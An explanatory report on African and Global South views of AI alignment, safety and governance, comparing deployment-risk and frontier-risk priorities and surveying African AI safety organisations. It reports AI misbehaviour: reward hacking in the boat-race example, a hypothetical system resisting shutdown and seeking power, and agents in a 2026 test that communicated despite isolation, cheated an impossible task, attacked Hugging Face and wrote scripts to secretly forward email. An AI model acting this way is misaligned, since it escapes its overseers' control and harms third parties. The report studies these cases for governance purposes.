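# Global South Perspectives on AI Alignment and Governance, and the African Institutions Working on Them

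## What do AI alignment and governance mean, and where does Africa stand in AI?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour reliably match human intentions and values. AI governance consists of the laws, policies, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. Much of the thinking in both fields has come from North America and Europe. In 2020, two policy organisations counted 214 initiatives on AI ethics, governance and social good, and 58% of them came from those two regions (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). People in Africa's 54 countries mostly encounter AI that companies elsewhere have designed. African researchers, officials and activists therefore ask whether these systems, and the rules around them, suit the people they affect.

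### Alignment, safety and governance

Alignment problems begin when what someone asks for differs from what they want. For example, a food-delivery company's routing software, set to cut delivery times, might send riders the wrong way down one-way streets because nobody included the riders' safety in its instructions. Something similar happened in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an AI system trained to maximise its score kept going in circles, scored highly and never finished the race.

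The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works at the AI company DeepMind, retells that case and divides alignment into a technical problem, how to make a system reliably follow a given set of values, and a normative one, which values those should be. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, doubts that engineers can solve the technical problem now and add whatever values people agree on later. A system that learns by maximising a numerical reward fits more readily with a moral theory that adds up happiness than with one based on rights that nobody may trade away. If that is correct, the choice of training method already narrows the choice of values, and people who join the discussion late will find part of it settled.

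AI safety is a wider term. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the prevention of unintended harm from AI systems, from technical failures to large social and economic effects. For example, clinic software that misses tuberculosis on chest X-rays is a safety problem. However, the paper's list of risks begins with deliberate misuse, such as police surveillance, and researchers still dispute how much social harm the term should cover. AI security is narrower and mainly concerns protecting models, data and infrastructure from attack.

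Governance covers what a society does about such problems through its rules and institutions. A law that obliges a lender to tell a customer why its app refused a loan is one example. A national AI strategy is another, but a weaker one, since a strategy states what a government intends and a law creates duties that a court or regulator can enforce. African governments are starting to see the need for laws as well as strategies, and Nigeria is among the first to draft one, writes Munga (2026), in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*

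### How developers train a language model

Tanzania's government tried to use AI to set priorities for road maintenance. Existing algorithms fell short because their developers had trained them on smooth roads in the United States and Europe, while more than 95% of Tanzania's roads are partially paved dirt. The government and a group of research scientists labelled Tanzanian road data by hand and trained a new algorithm from scratch, as Anthony and colleagues recount.

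Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depend on data in the same way. Developers collect an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and train the model to predict the next word or word fragment. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. The model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason this way, but it also picks up the habits and prejudices of the people who wrote the text. In a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text or speech, the model has little to learn from.

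A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests, so developers train it further. They give it examples of good answers, then ask people to compare several answers to the same prompt and choose the best one. A second model learns to predict those choices, and its predictions serve as a reward in further training, which makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. Companies also use AI models for some of the rating, based on principles the companies have written. A rating, like the score in the boat race, is only a stand-in for what people want. Raters may prefer a confident answer to a correct one, and a rater who cannot read Hausa cannot judge an answer in Hausa.

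Many products add a guardrail model, a separate model that checks the user's prompt or the main model's answer and flags unsafe ones so that the product can block them. It gives some protection when the main model's training fails, and a company can replace it without retraining the main model. But a guardrail model has its own training data, so it can have the same gaps.

### "Global South" and "Global Majority"

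"Global South" refers to the countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia that have less wealth and less power over international rules. Some authors prefer "Global Majority", which shifts attention from states to people. The writer Rosemary Campbell-Stephens uses it for people who are Black, Asian, Brown, of dual heritage, indigenous to the global south, or racialised as ethnic minorities. Together, these groups make up most of humanity.

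Anthony and colleagues, who write for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, use "Global South" for states and institutions, and "Global Majority" for individuals and communities who live with long-standing disparities of power. They make this distinction because many harms from AI depend more on how much power people have than on where they live. In the United States, for instance, racial bias in commercial healthcare algorithms cut the number of Black patients identified for necessary care by more than half, and the term "Global South" doesn't cover those patients.

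Both terms group together places that have very little in common when it comes to AI. China hosts one of the world's largest data centre industries and has financed most of it domestically. *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026) identifies Malaysia, India and Brazil as the main destinations for foreign investment in data centres among emerging economies. It also reports that investors announced about $33 billion of cross-border data centre projects for the whole of Africa from 2016 to September 2025, while Microsoft alone announced $17.5 billion for India in December 2025.

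### Africa's position in figures

Africa has 18% of the world's population, according to the World Economic Forum's *How shared digital infrastructure can bridge the gap in Africa* (2025). The Africa Data Centres Association, an industry body, puts the share at 20% in its 2026 report. By either figure, Africa would have nearly a fifth of the world's internet users, computing and language technology if these were distributed evenly by population.

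The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimated that 36% of Africa's population used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide (*Almost three-quarters of the population are online*, 2025). The Africa figure excludes Egypt and several other countries, which the ITU places in a separate Arab States region, where the figure was 70%. In November 2026 the ITU raised its world estimate to 76% and put low-income countries at 32% (ITU, 2026). Its estimate for low-income countries a year earlier was 23%, but the ITU revises past estimates with each edition, so the difference does not measure one year's growth.

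The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, measures something slightly different and covers all 54 countries. In November 2026 it found that mobile broadband networks reached 92% of Africans, but only 28% used mobile internet on a device of their own. The remaining 64% lived within coverage but did not use it (Nairametrics, 2026, *GSMA says Africa has 64% mobile internet usage gap*), so lack of coverage is no longer the main barrier for most people offline. The GSMA blames the price of smartphones, weak digital skills and a shortage of local content. The price of data also matters. In the least developed countries, the poorest group in the UN's classification, ITU puts the median cost of a basic mobile data plan at 6.1% of average income, about three times the usual affordability target of 2%.

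South Africa dropped a 9% tax on cheap smartphones in April 2025, and the GSMA reports that monthly sales of entry-level phones rose from about 250,000 that March to 460,000 in February 2026. The rise is large, but some of it may have other causes, and the figures come from an industry that wants lower taxes. Access to electricity is a more basic limit. Munga cites a World Bank estimate that only 53% of people in sub-Saharan Africa have it.

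**Data centres.** Africa has 0.6% of the world's data centre capacity, according to the Africa Data Centres Association's 2026 report. *Africa's data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push* (Mzekandaba, 2026) gives the association's figures as 360 megawatts of active capacity in Africa and 5.5 gigawatts worldwide, but these would make Africa's share about 6.5%. A 0.6% share implies a world total of about 60 gigawatts, so the 5.5 gigawatt figure must be an error or describe something narrower. *Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute Capacity* (Okonji, April 2026) reports a higher estimate of African capacity from Xalam Analytics, 500 to 600 megawatts, which is still no more than 1% of 60 gigawatts.

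Data centres in Africa used less than one kilowatt-hour of electricity per inhabitant in 2024, the lowest figure of any region, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*.

This number is only a rough guide to AI capacity, because most data centres do ordinary work such as storing files and processing payments. A small share of capacity also does not stop people using AI, since someone in Lagos can use a chatbot that runs on a server in Ireland. It has more effect on who can train models, who can get the processors to test them, and whose law applies to the data.

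Africans speak about 2,000 languages, and a widely repeated claim is that AI models support only 42 of them. Capital FM, a Kenyan broadcaster, was still repeating it in October 2026. The figure comes from a June 2025 review, *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues, 2025), which only recorded the African languages listed in the documentation of 20 models. The review found no clear documentation of the languages supported by the large commercial models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, so the 42 comes mainly from smaller research models. One of these, mBERT, covers 104 languages, of which six are African; a selection proportional to the world's languages would include about 30. NLLB-200, a translation model, has the best coverage, with 38 African languages out of 200.

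The figure of 42 therefore does not describe the chatbots people use in late 2026, which may handle more languages, well or badly. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) notes that two research models built for African languages, SERENGETI and Cheetah, cover about 517. In all these counts, "support" means only that a language appeared in the training data, not that the model handles it well.

Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy are the only African languages that appear in every multilingual model Hussen and colleagues compared. Hausa is not among them, though it has several times as many speakers as Afrikaans. They attribute the pattern more to where people had already created digital materials than to how many people speak a language. They also found that the models handle just three of the 23 scripts in active use on the continent.

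### Differences within Africa

Continental averages, like the label "Global South", hide large differences. South Africa has 12 official languages, an upper-middle-income economy and 55 data centres, roughly a quarter of the 211 that Clyde & Co's *Legal aspects of data centres in Africa* (2026) counts for the continent. Daily Maverick (2025) reported that South Africa's data centres are projected to use 25 kilowatt-hours of electricity per person by 2030, compared with 2 in the rest of Africa. The projection for the United States is 1,200.

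Nigerians are poorer on average, and they speak more than 500 languages. A model would need to cover far more than Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo to serve them properly. Nigeria, like South Africa, has drawn more than $5 billion in data centre investment since 2020. Yet 140 million Nigerians live within mobile coverage and stay offline.

Rwanda is a small country where nearly everyone speaks Kinyarwanda. It is much poorer than South Africa, but in July 2024 it was one of only six African countries with a standalone AI strategy, along with Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius and Senegal. Amharic, the working language of Ethiopia's federal government, is the best-represented African language in the models that Hussen and colleagues reviewed. But Ethiopia is one of the UN's least developed countries, a group in which about a third of people were online in 2025, so an Amharic speaker there may have no internet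 connection to use those models.

None of these figures measures AI use directly, though most AI use requires a connection. Legal capacity is even harder to compare. By early 2026, more than 40 African countries had a data protection law or authority and 15 had a national AI strategy, but the Africa Data Centres Association adds that enforcement often lags for lack of staff, money and technical expertise.

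Segun and colleagues acknowledge this diversity but still argue for a continental approach. They write that African countries share a history of outside powers overriding their sovereignty and are now between competing powers again, so these countries will have more influence if they coordinate through the African Union. This argument is about bargaining strength and does not require Nigerians and Rwandans to want the same things from AI.

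### Three questions

Kofi Yeboah of the Mozilla Foundation told Capital FM that missing infrastructure gets most of the attention, but "a gap in who decides is harder to close". Most disputes about AI in Africa are about who decides, and they center on three questions.

Anthony and colleagues argue that the main AI risks in the Global South today come more from long-standing patterns of extraction and exclusion than from the system failures that safety researchers in richer countries focus on.

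Some researchers hope that AI systems can learn values from human behaviour, so that developers don't have to choose whose values to build in. Gabriel replies that somebody must still decide whose behaviour the systems learn from.

A government can pass a law but lack the staff to enforce it. An individual's complaint to a big technology company may not reach the people responsible for policy, because these companies tend to keep their policy and responsible-AI teams at headquarters, often in the United States. The regional office that answers the complaint usually handles sales and operations.

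## Which AI risks do African researchers put first?

African researchers who write about AI risk name many of the same dangers, but they disagree about which should get scarce staff and money first. Much of the disagreement concerns the difference between model risk and deployment risk. Model risk comes from what a model can do, such as deceive people or help with a cyberattack. Deployment risk comes from how particular institutions use a system among particular people.

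Liz Orembo, of the think tank Research ICT Africa, sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She thinks international safety work concentrates on model risk and overlooks much of the deployment risk. Cecil Abungu, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and four co-authors think Global South countries need to pay much closer attention to the most capable models.

### How a model can pass its tests and still do harm

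*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) responds to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. The safety session dealt with making national frameworks compatible, which assumes that countries agree on what safety is. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, focus on whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons, enable cyberattacks, deceive its evaluators or act unsafely on its own. Orembo calls these concerns legitimate, but a credit-scoring system that shuts informal workers out of loans could pass all of these checks because none covers lending.

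Another of her examples is an automated welfare system that offers no appeal. She mentions it only in passing and names no country, but invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose a ministry pays a grant to a million eligible families, and a model rechecks them every year and wrongly cuts off 2%, or 20,000 families in the first year. If caseworkers and tribunals restore the grant to three-quarters of them, 5,000 stay cut off. Without appeals, all 20,000 do. After five yearly checks, assuming the mistakes fall at random, about 25,000 families have lost the grant where appeals exist and about 96,000 where they don't. The model is the same in both cases, so testing only the model would not reveal the difference.

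The same model may also make more mistakes in another country because its inputs are worse. A welfare model checks applicants against records, but people who work informally often have no payslips or tax returns, and someone whose name is spelled differently in two databases may look like a fraud. A developer would discover the higher error rate only by testing the model on that country's records.

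Orembo makes a similar argument about the tools of AI governance. Transparency reports, risk categories and voluntary commitments have an effect when somebody acts on them, as when a journalist reads a report, a regulator opens an inquiry and a court orders compensation. These tools depend on working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity and connectivity, formal labour markets that generate records, and a press and civil society strong enough to expose failures. Without these, a company can publish an accurate account of its system's errors and face no consequences.

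She cites the *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in support. She says the UN panel found that AI risks fall disproportionately on the Global South, and that AI systems are least predictable in settings with few resources. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, says on the United Nations page presenting the report that AI's benefits arrive where institutions, skills and data already exist.

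One objection is that a paper-based welfare office without appeals also harms people, so the fault may lie in administrative law rather than AI. The remedy does seem to lie there, but automation can remove the clerk an applicant might have argued with, and it can repeat one mistake across a whole country. The limited evidence is a bigger weakness. Apart from some mistranslated medical instructions, Orembo gives types of harm rather than documented cases, and she gives no counts. Counts would be scarce if, as she argues, deployment harms go largely unmeasured, but without them nobody can yet say how these harms compare in size with the ones the safety institutes study.

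### The case for attention to the most capable systems

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, build an argument that comes down to five premises:

1. Companies will probably build "highly capable AI" within five to ten years. These systems would do economically valuable work at least as well as people and pursue long-term goals with little supervision.
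2. The systems will spread almost everywhere, because businesses and governments will want the efficiency. In Myanmar, internet use rose from under 1% of the population in 2011 to about 44% in 2020, and hate speech spread along with the useful services.
3. They will do more damage where certain weaknesses already exist, and many Global South countries have those weaknesses.
4. Domestic measures will have limited effect. People can get around a block with a virtual private network, the relevant data centres may be abroad, and regulators lack experts and money.
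5. Companies are still developing these systems, so governments and researchers elsewhere can still influence them.

They conclude that Global South countries need more than a general concern about AI. They recommend that these countries appoint expert study groups on highly capable AI, address it specifically in their policies, and form coalitions to press the leading companies and Western governments.

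The third premise rests on six possible harms.

| Harm | How highly capable AI could cause it | Existing weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A harsher economy | Companies in rich countries automate work they now send abroad | Economies that compete on cheap labour |
| More damaging wars | Autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and new bioweapons become available to more fighters | Recurring armed conflict |
| Lasting authoritarian rule | AI agents watch and censor dissenters without pause, and don't refuse orders out of conscience | Histories of repression, weak courts and regulators |
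| Manipulation | Systems that know their users well gain their trust | High trust in technology, less schooling |
| Cultural subordination | Training data and human feedback favour Western norms | Cultures that already have less global influence |
| Mass death | A misaligned system resists shutdown and seeks power | None specific to the Global South |

Human extinction, the last harm, needs a separate argument because it would affect every country. The paper argues that developers may specify a reward badly, as in the boat race, or human raters may approve behaviour they should have rejected. A capable system that learns the wrong goal then has reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, since both help it reach that goal. The paper adds that deaths in the Global South would be particularly unjust if they came from technology that mainly benefits richer countries.

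The evidence for the other rows is uneven. For manipulation, the paper cites a study that found high trust in AI in Brazil, China, India and South Africa. Only one of these countries is African, and the paper excludes China from its definition of the Global South. It infers the link between schooling and manipulation from research on belief in misinformation.

The fourth premise also doesn't fully support the argument. People can use a virtual private network to get around a chatbot ban, but a ministry still chooses the software for its own welfare office. A government too weak to police AI at home may also have little influence over OpenAI or Washington. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) had already examined the role of Global South countries in governing catastrophic AI risk. The 2024 paper mainly proposes coalitions as a way for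 these countries to gain influence, so its conclusion depends on whether they can bargain together.

### A map that includes both kinds of risk

Abungu also co-wrote the African Agenda paper with Segun and 23 others, including Scott Timcke of Orembo's institute. The paper sorts risks into the three categories of the 2025 International AI Safety Report.

**Malicious use** means that somebody intends harm. In the paper, this category covers surveillance, election manipulation, terrorist propaganda, sexual deepfakes of women and financial crime. In Ghana, fraudsters use deepfakes to impersonate relatives in mobile money scams.

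**Malfunction** means a system fails without anyone intending it. A power cut may interrupt a diagnostic tool, or a lending model may reject more black South African women because past lending data left them out. The paper describes the lending case as anecdotal.

**Systemic risk** comes from the effects of AI use across a society, and can arise even when each system works as designed. Job losses and environmental damage are examples.

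The map shows that a list of African priorities can include both model risk and deployment risk, though some items are oddly placed. For example, dependence on American and Chinese technology companies appears under malicious use, although most of the paper's examples are ordinary investments in cloud services and data centres. More seriously, the map has no clear place for a system that pursues a goal nobody intended. Such systems became a practical problem within a year of the map's publication. The phrase "loss of control" appears in a heading about military AI, but the text below it is about drone accidents and armed groups that hijack or misuse technology. The malfunction category covers only unreliability and bias.

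### Jobs in outsourced services

Segun and colleagues and Abungu's group both expect AI to erode Africa's advantage in outsourced work such as call centres, accounting, data labelling and IT support. Companies in rich countries send this work to Nairobi or Accra because wages there are lower. If software can do it for even less, low wages no longer attract these companies, and they bring the work home. Segun and colleagues add that entry-level jobs are the most exposed, while India and sub-Saharan Africa will supply about two-thirds of new workers in the coming years.

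In *Preparing for AI in the BPO and ITES Sector in Africa*, Scott, Natabaalo and colleagues (2025) divided 36 job roles in business process outsourcing (BPO) and IT-enabled services (ITES) into 130 tasks and scored how likely AI was to automate each one within five years. About 40% of the tasks were at high risk. Caribou, which co-produced the study, says only 10% are fully resistant to automation. More than half the tasks in junior roles were automatable. Women hold a disproportionate share of those roles and face a 10% higher risk than men.

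The study counts just over one million workers in the sector across Africa, about 2% of the world total. Segun and colleagues cite a Kenyan trade body's figure of almost two million "digital workers" in Kenya alone, which must be based on a much wider definition.

Workers whose tasks are at risk will not necessarily lose their jobs. Norah, a customer service agent in Uganda whom the researchers interviewed, uses an AI assistant that suggests four replies to each query. Her employer raised her target from 20 queries per shift to at least 30 and cut the response time from ten minutes to two. At that pace, two agents can do the work of three, so the third agent's job depends on whether the company finds more customers.

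Cape Town's call centres employ more than 100,000 people and added 11,400 jobs in the past year, according to *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer* (Whitehead, 2026). AI handles the routine calls, so workers get the harder ones and need longer training. This account comes from industry leaders and a city official, who have an interest in making the sector look good.

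The Philippines has a much larger outsourcing industry, which may indicate what comes next. Human Resources Director's *AI was meant to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026) reports that the industry there had about 1.9 million workers at the end of 2025 and was forecast to have 1.96 million a year later. However, the industry body cut its 2028 target from 2.5 million jobs to between 1.85 and 2.14 million, partly because of AI. The article also cites the research firm Gartner, which predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per customer problem resolved, more than many offshore agents cost now. If Gartner is right, low wages could protect some of these jobs for longer than Abungu's group expects.

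Kenya's best-known recent job losses came in April 2026, when the data-labelling company Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026). The layoffs show how much the work depends on a few American clients, but they aren't evidence that AI replaced the workers. Scott and colleagues had projected that AI data services would grow by 37% a year, faster than any other large group of jobs in the sector.

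So far, the evidence points more to slower growth and harder work than to collapse, but the risk is not small. Scott and colleagues projected 1.8 million additional outsourcing jobs in Africa by 2030, and Kenya's government planned for a million over five years. If companies never create those jobs, redundancy figures won't include the young people who would have held them.

### Environmental costs

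Segun and colleagues make two environmental arguments. The first is that emissions from AI anywhere add to climate change, which harms Africa disproportionately even though the continent runs little AI. They cite an International Monetary Fund projection that AI could add about 1.7 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide between 2025 and 2030. The second is that data centres and discarded hardware can do local damage, by using scarce water and power or by exposing informal recyclers to toxic waste.

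Many of the paper's figures are old or too broad to show AI's share. Its estimate that training can emit up to 626,000 pounds of carbon dioxide comes from research on models from 2019. Its water figures, which rise from 21.2 billion litres in 2014 to 66 billion in 2023, cover all data centres in the United States. Its total of 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022 includes every kind of discarded electronics. The paper notes that newer models may use energy more efficiently and that closed-loop cooling could reduce water demand.

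Africa's data centres use so little electricity that the strain from local AI is still a future problem in most of the continent. That strain is closer in South Africa, which has many of the data centres. In *Of agents and agency* (Daily Maverick, 2026), two Stellenbosch University researchers complain that foreign companies building data centres there do not disclose their energy or water use. Without those figures, a town short of water cannot judge how a new data centre would affect its supply. This is a deployment risk in Orembo's sense, because testing a model would not reveal it and a disclosure rule needs a regulator to enforce it. Electronic waste poses a similar problem, since only 11 African countries have a national law or policy on it.

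### Agents that acted without authorisation

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) on cybersecurity problems when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. MyJoyOnline's *Unexpected chat between OpenAI agents led to Hugging Face hack* summarises the investigations by OpenAI and the independent evaluator METR. Over one week, 1,206 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and more than 700 joined the attack. METR found that OpenAI had unintentionally given them an impossible task, which led them to look for ways to cheat.

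On 18 November of the same year, OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

The Hugging Face attack is a problem for Orembo's position, because she describes deployment risks as those that arise after a system leaves the laboratory, and these agents harmed another company during a test. Better courts and welfare appeals in the victim's country would not have stopped them. Joe Ageyo, editor-in-chief of the Nation Media Group, makes this point in *When artificial intelligence models begin to 'steal', Africa must pause and think*, arguing that by the time a regulator decides how people may use a model, its creators have already decided what it can do. African countries that import models also take on safety assumptions they had no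 part in setting.

The attack does support her view that risk depends on institutions as well as code. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN scientific panel, named three conditions that together could cause people to lose control of an AI system: its goal is misaligned, it is capable enough to act on that goal, and nothing in its surroundings prevents it. He says in Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures* that all three were present at OpenAI. The panel's experts acknowledged that the test had not followed basic cybersecurity practices, so a well-funded American company lacked part of the safe background that Orembo finds missing elsewhere.

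Model capability can also harm people in Africa directly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russia-linked spying operation that used the company's Claude models against a North African government technology authority. The operators took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies. This was malicious use, not loss of control, because people directed the operation. The government could have lost these records even if it had never bought any AI.

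Karen Allen of the Institute for Security Studies notes that some 45 African governments now run digital systems for public services, and that exposure will grow unless their security keeps pace (summarised in iAfrica's *ISS: AI Agents Used to Breach North African Government Database*). Orembo worries about identity schemes that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse. People in such a scheme can't keep their records out of a vulnerable database.

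The consultant Gleb Tsipursky, writing for iAfrica, suggests judging an agent by its permissions as well as its capability. A weaker model that can change many records may be more dangerous than a stronger one confined to a secure test environment. In the welfare example, a model that only flags cases for a clerk is safer than an agent that stops payments itself. A ministry that gave an agent this power would need an appeals office. It would also need evidence about model risk, specifically how the agent behaves when it cannot complete a task within the rules.

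### Do the two positions conflict?

Orembo's argument is compatible with that of Abungu's group, and both treat weak institutions as an important part of the risk. The CIGI paper's argument about authoritarian rule relies on corrupt courts, poorly enforced privacy laws and underfunded civil society, which are nearly the same gaps that Orembo lists. Most of the paper's six harms also require an employer, an army or a government to use the technology.

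Some African researchers worry about both AI-enabled disasters and injustice. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* recounts a webinar on the African Agenda paper. At the webinar, Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI said he had prompted an AI agent without safety guardrails to design toxic substances, and he warned against waiting for a disaster before acting. Timcke agreed that Africa could not neglect this danger, and added that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some."

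These priorities compete for people and money. A specialist who spends a month testing whether a model can help with bioweapons cannot spend that month examining a welfare system. Institutes in richer countries already test for bioweapons risks, while few people outside Africa have the access or motive to study a Kenyan ministry's records. That is a reason for African testers to put Orembo's priority first. The competition may be weaker than it seems, though, because Abungu's group mostly asks for study groups and diplomacy, which need fewer technical staff.

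How soon dangerous systems arrive also matters. Abungu's group wrote in December 2024 about systems five to ten years away, and the Hugging Face attack came 19 months later. The agents in that attack did not have every ability in the paper's definition of such systems, but they pursued an unauthorised goal together and on a large scale. The attack strengthens the case against leaving model risk for later, but it does not show that an African government could have changed how OpenAI ran its test.

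A conflict could arise over access to technology. According to Daily Maverick, some leaders of American AI companies have asked Washington for strict export controls on advanced chips bound for China and other regions, with exceptions for close allies. Such controls might slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, but they could also deprive African institutions of the computing power they need to test imported systems, as Orembo wants them to do.

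## Which African institutions work on these questions?

African organisations that work on AI risk differ in roughly the same way as Abungu and Orembo. Some train people to study the most capable AI systems. Several of these grew out of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and spends heavily on preventing catastrophes. Others work on policy, human rights or African languages, mostly with money from foreign governments and foundations. Nearly all of the organisations are in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria or Uganda, so French-speaking and Arabic-speaking Africa has almost none of them.

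On 17 September 2025, Research ICT Africa wrote that Africa still had no dedicated policy centre or research institute for AI safety. The University of Cape Town launched one eleven days later. The claim was a little harsh even when it appeared, because programmes in Kenya and South Africa were already training AI safety researchers. It came from the African Agenda paper, which presumably referred to something larger and more permanent, since Cecil Abungu, one of its authors, coordinates the Kenyan programme.

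### Organisations that study advanced AI

**The ILINA Program** in Kenya trains early-career African researchers through its Junior Research Fellowship. It held its first programme in 2023, according to a former fellow's biography in ASLI's *The Crew*. That fellow, a lawyer, designed an undergraduate workshop on outer space governance and longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is one of today's main moral priorities.

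By 2025 the ILINA Program's AI agenda focused on catastrophic risks. The *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* invited research on how to prevent large-scale biological attacks, how to make Global South governments more concerned about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), and how those governments could influence AI development. Abungu's own papers are about the last topic.

The 2026 fellowship had a technical track as well as a governance track, according to Effective Altruism's *Junior Research Fellowship*. For the governance track, ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* lists seven research areas:

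- **African AI policymaking:** turning test results and data on AI's effects in Africa into advice for governments.
- **European Union law:** how the EU's AI Act will affect Global South countries, and how those that borrow from it should adapt it.
- **Whistleblowers:** whether existing laws protect employees who report dangerous AI.
- **Misuse:** designing and running tests for manipulation, biological and chemical hazards, surveillance, censorship and misuse in fields such as healthcare.
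- **Threat modelling:** mapping the steps by which AI could cause harm in Global South countries.
- **AI agents:** how the law of agency, contract and civil wrongs applies to systems that act on their own.
- **Legal doctrine:** who is liable for harm that was difficult to predict.

ILINA wants fellows to work out which whistleblower reports about dangerous AI models the law would protect. Laws often protect an employee who reports wrongdoing on a "reasonable belief". An accountant who finds false invoices can point to them as evidence, but an engineer who thinks an unreleased model could help someone build a weapon may have only a few test results, which other experts interpret differently. The model may also not break any existing rule.

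This list is closer to Orembo's concerns than the 2025 one. It covers surveillance and healthcare, and doesn't contain the word "existential". However, threat-modelling projects should focus on harms that would not occur without frontier AI, and ordinary welfare or lending software can do most of its damage without frontier AI. So far, ILINA has mainly trained people. In an appeal to donors, it says its alumni have joined leading fellowships and AI governance organisations.

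**AI Safety South Africa**, in Cape Town, does more technical work. It also has roots in effective altruism. In 2023 a student group at the University of Cape Town organised a workshop on AI safety and governance, which Effective Altruism UCT's *The First South African Workshop on AI Safety and Governance* (2023) describes as the country's first. Benjamin Sturgeon, who spoke there, became strategic director of AI Safety South Africa. The organisation was previously called AI Safety Cape Town, and its *Community Update* under that name advertised a talk on tests of autonomous capabilities that its team was developing for Britain's AI safety institute. A donation page for the Cape Institute for Safe AI uses AI Safety South Africa's description word for word, so the group may be changing its name again.

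Its most visible output is a three-month fellowship in cooperative AI, the study of how AI agents can work well with people and with one another. Ten fellows took part from January to April 2026, with mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions. About one applicant in 100 got a place, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The foundation describes three of the projects:

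- Oscar Duys and Joseph Low built Habermolt, a tool for exploring whether AI agents can find out what people think and represent them faithfully in a discussion with other agents.
- Omer Abead designed a test of whether an agent knows when it is appropriate to share private information with other agents.
- Akash Kundu studied cooperation between similar agents. Two agents may each gain by betraying the other, but if they can tell that they reason alike, each can expect the other to make the same choice. Cooperation then becomes the better option for both.

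These questions soon became less abstract. Three months after the fellowship ended, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face.

None of the three projects is specifically about Africa. The organisers wanted an international group, and only two of the fellows' eight countries, South Africa and Sudan, are African. In its funding appeal, AI Safety South Africa presented Cape Town as a cheaper base than Britain or the United States, and as an option for researchers who face visa restrictions in those countries. It also listed African talent among its aims, so the programme is partly a way for Africans to enter the field and partly a global research programme based in Africa.

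**The Equiano Institute** has had much less money. Its founder, Jonas Kgomo, spoke at the 2023 workshop, when the institute was a new grassroots lab. The Equiano Project's *AI Alignment Research Lab for Africa* proposed to train African researchers and study how to align language models for low-resource languages. In a later progress report, the institute lists a fellowship, peer-reviewed papers and training for United Nations diplomats, and says all its researchers are volunteers.

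**The Centre for AI Security and Access** (CASA) works on the dilemma that countries without their own frontier models want access to them, but wider access can also help people who would misuse them. It says it addresses this through research, diplomacy and practical tools. Its remit is the Global Majority, not Africa alone. Sumaya Nur Adan leads its work, and she, Abungu and Malonza wrote the 2023 paper on Global South influence. She previously advised the British government on AI risk, according to her page at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where she is a research affiliate.

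**AI Safety Nigeria** relies on volunteers and on the personal time of its founder, Ayuba Tuodolo. Its *Learn & Launch* describes a monthly training and mentoring series that began in December 2025. The group also organised what it calls Nigeria's first AI safety summit, where the head of the government's information technology agency gave the keynote.

A second group with a similar name, AI Safety Hub Nigeria, started in 2025 and has a leadership team of six. Its *Building Africa's Pipeline Into Global AI Safety* describes a free four-week online course and plans to set up groups on university campuses. The organization bases its case for the work partly on deployment risks, such as loan apps that lack Nigerian data and content moderators that don't understand Nigerian languages, but its training prepares people for international AI safety fellowships.

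AI Safety East Africa, another volunteer group, provides the closest thing to completion figures. It enrolled 40 learners from Ethiopia, Tanzania, Uganda, Kenya, Rwanda and Sudan, and 22 finished. The course produced several promising projects, but the group had no money or staff to continue them. For a small organisation, teaching people the basics may be easier than employing them afterwards.

### The African Hub in Cape Town

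The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security belongs to both groups. The University of Cape Town (UCT) and the Global Center on AI Governance launched it on 28 September 2025, with a three-year plan for research, training and policy work. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) fund it. Jonathan Shock, a UCT mathematician, and Rachel Adams, the Global Center's chief executive, lead it.

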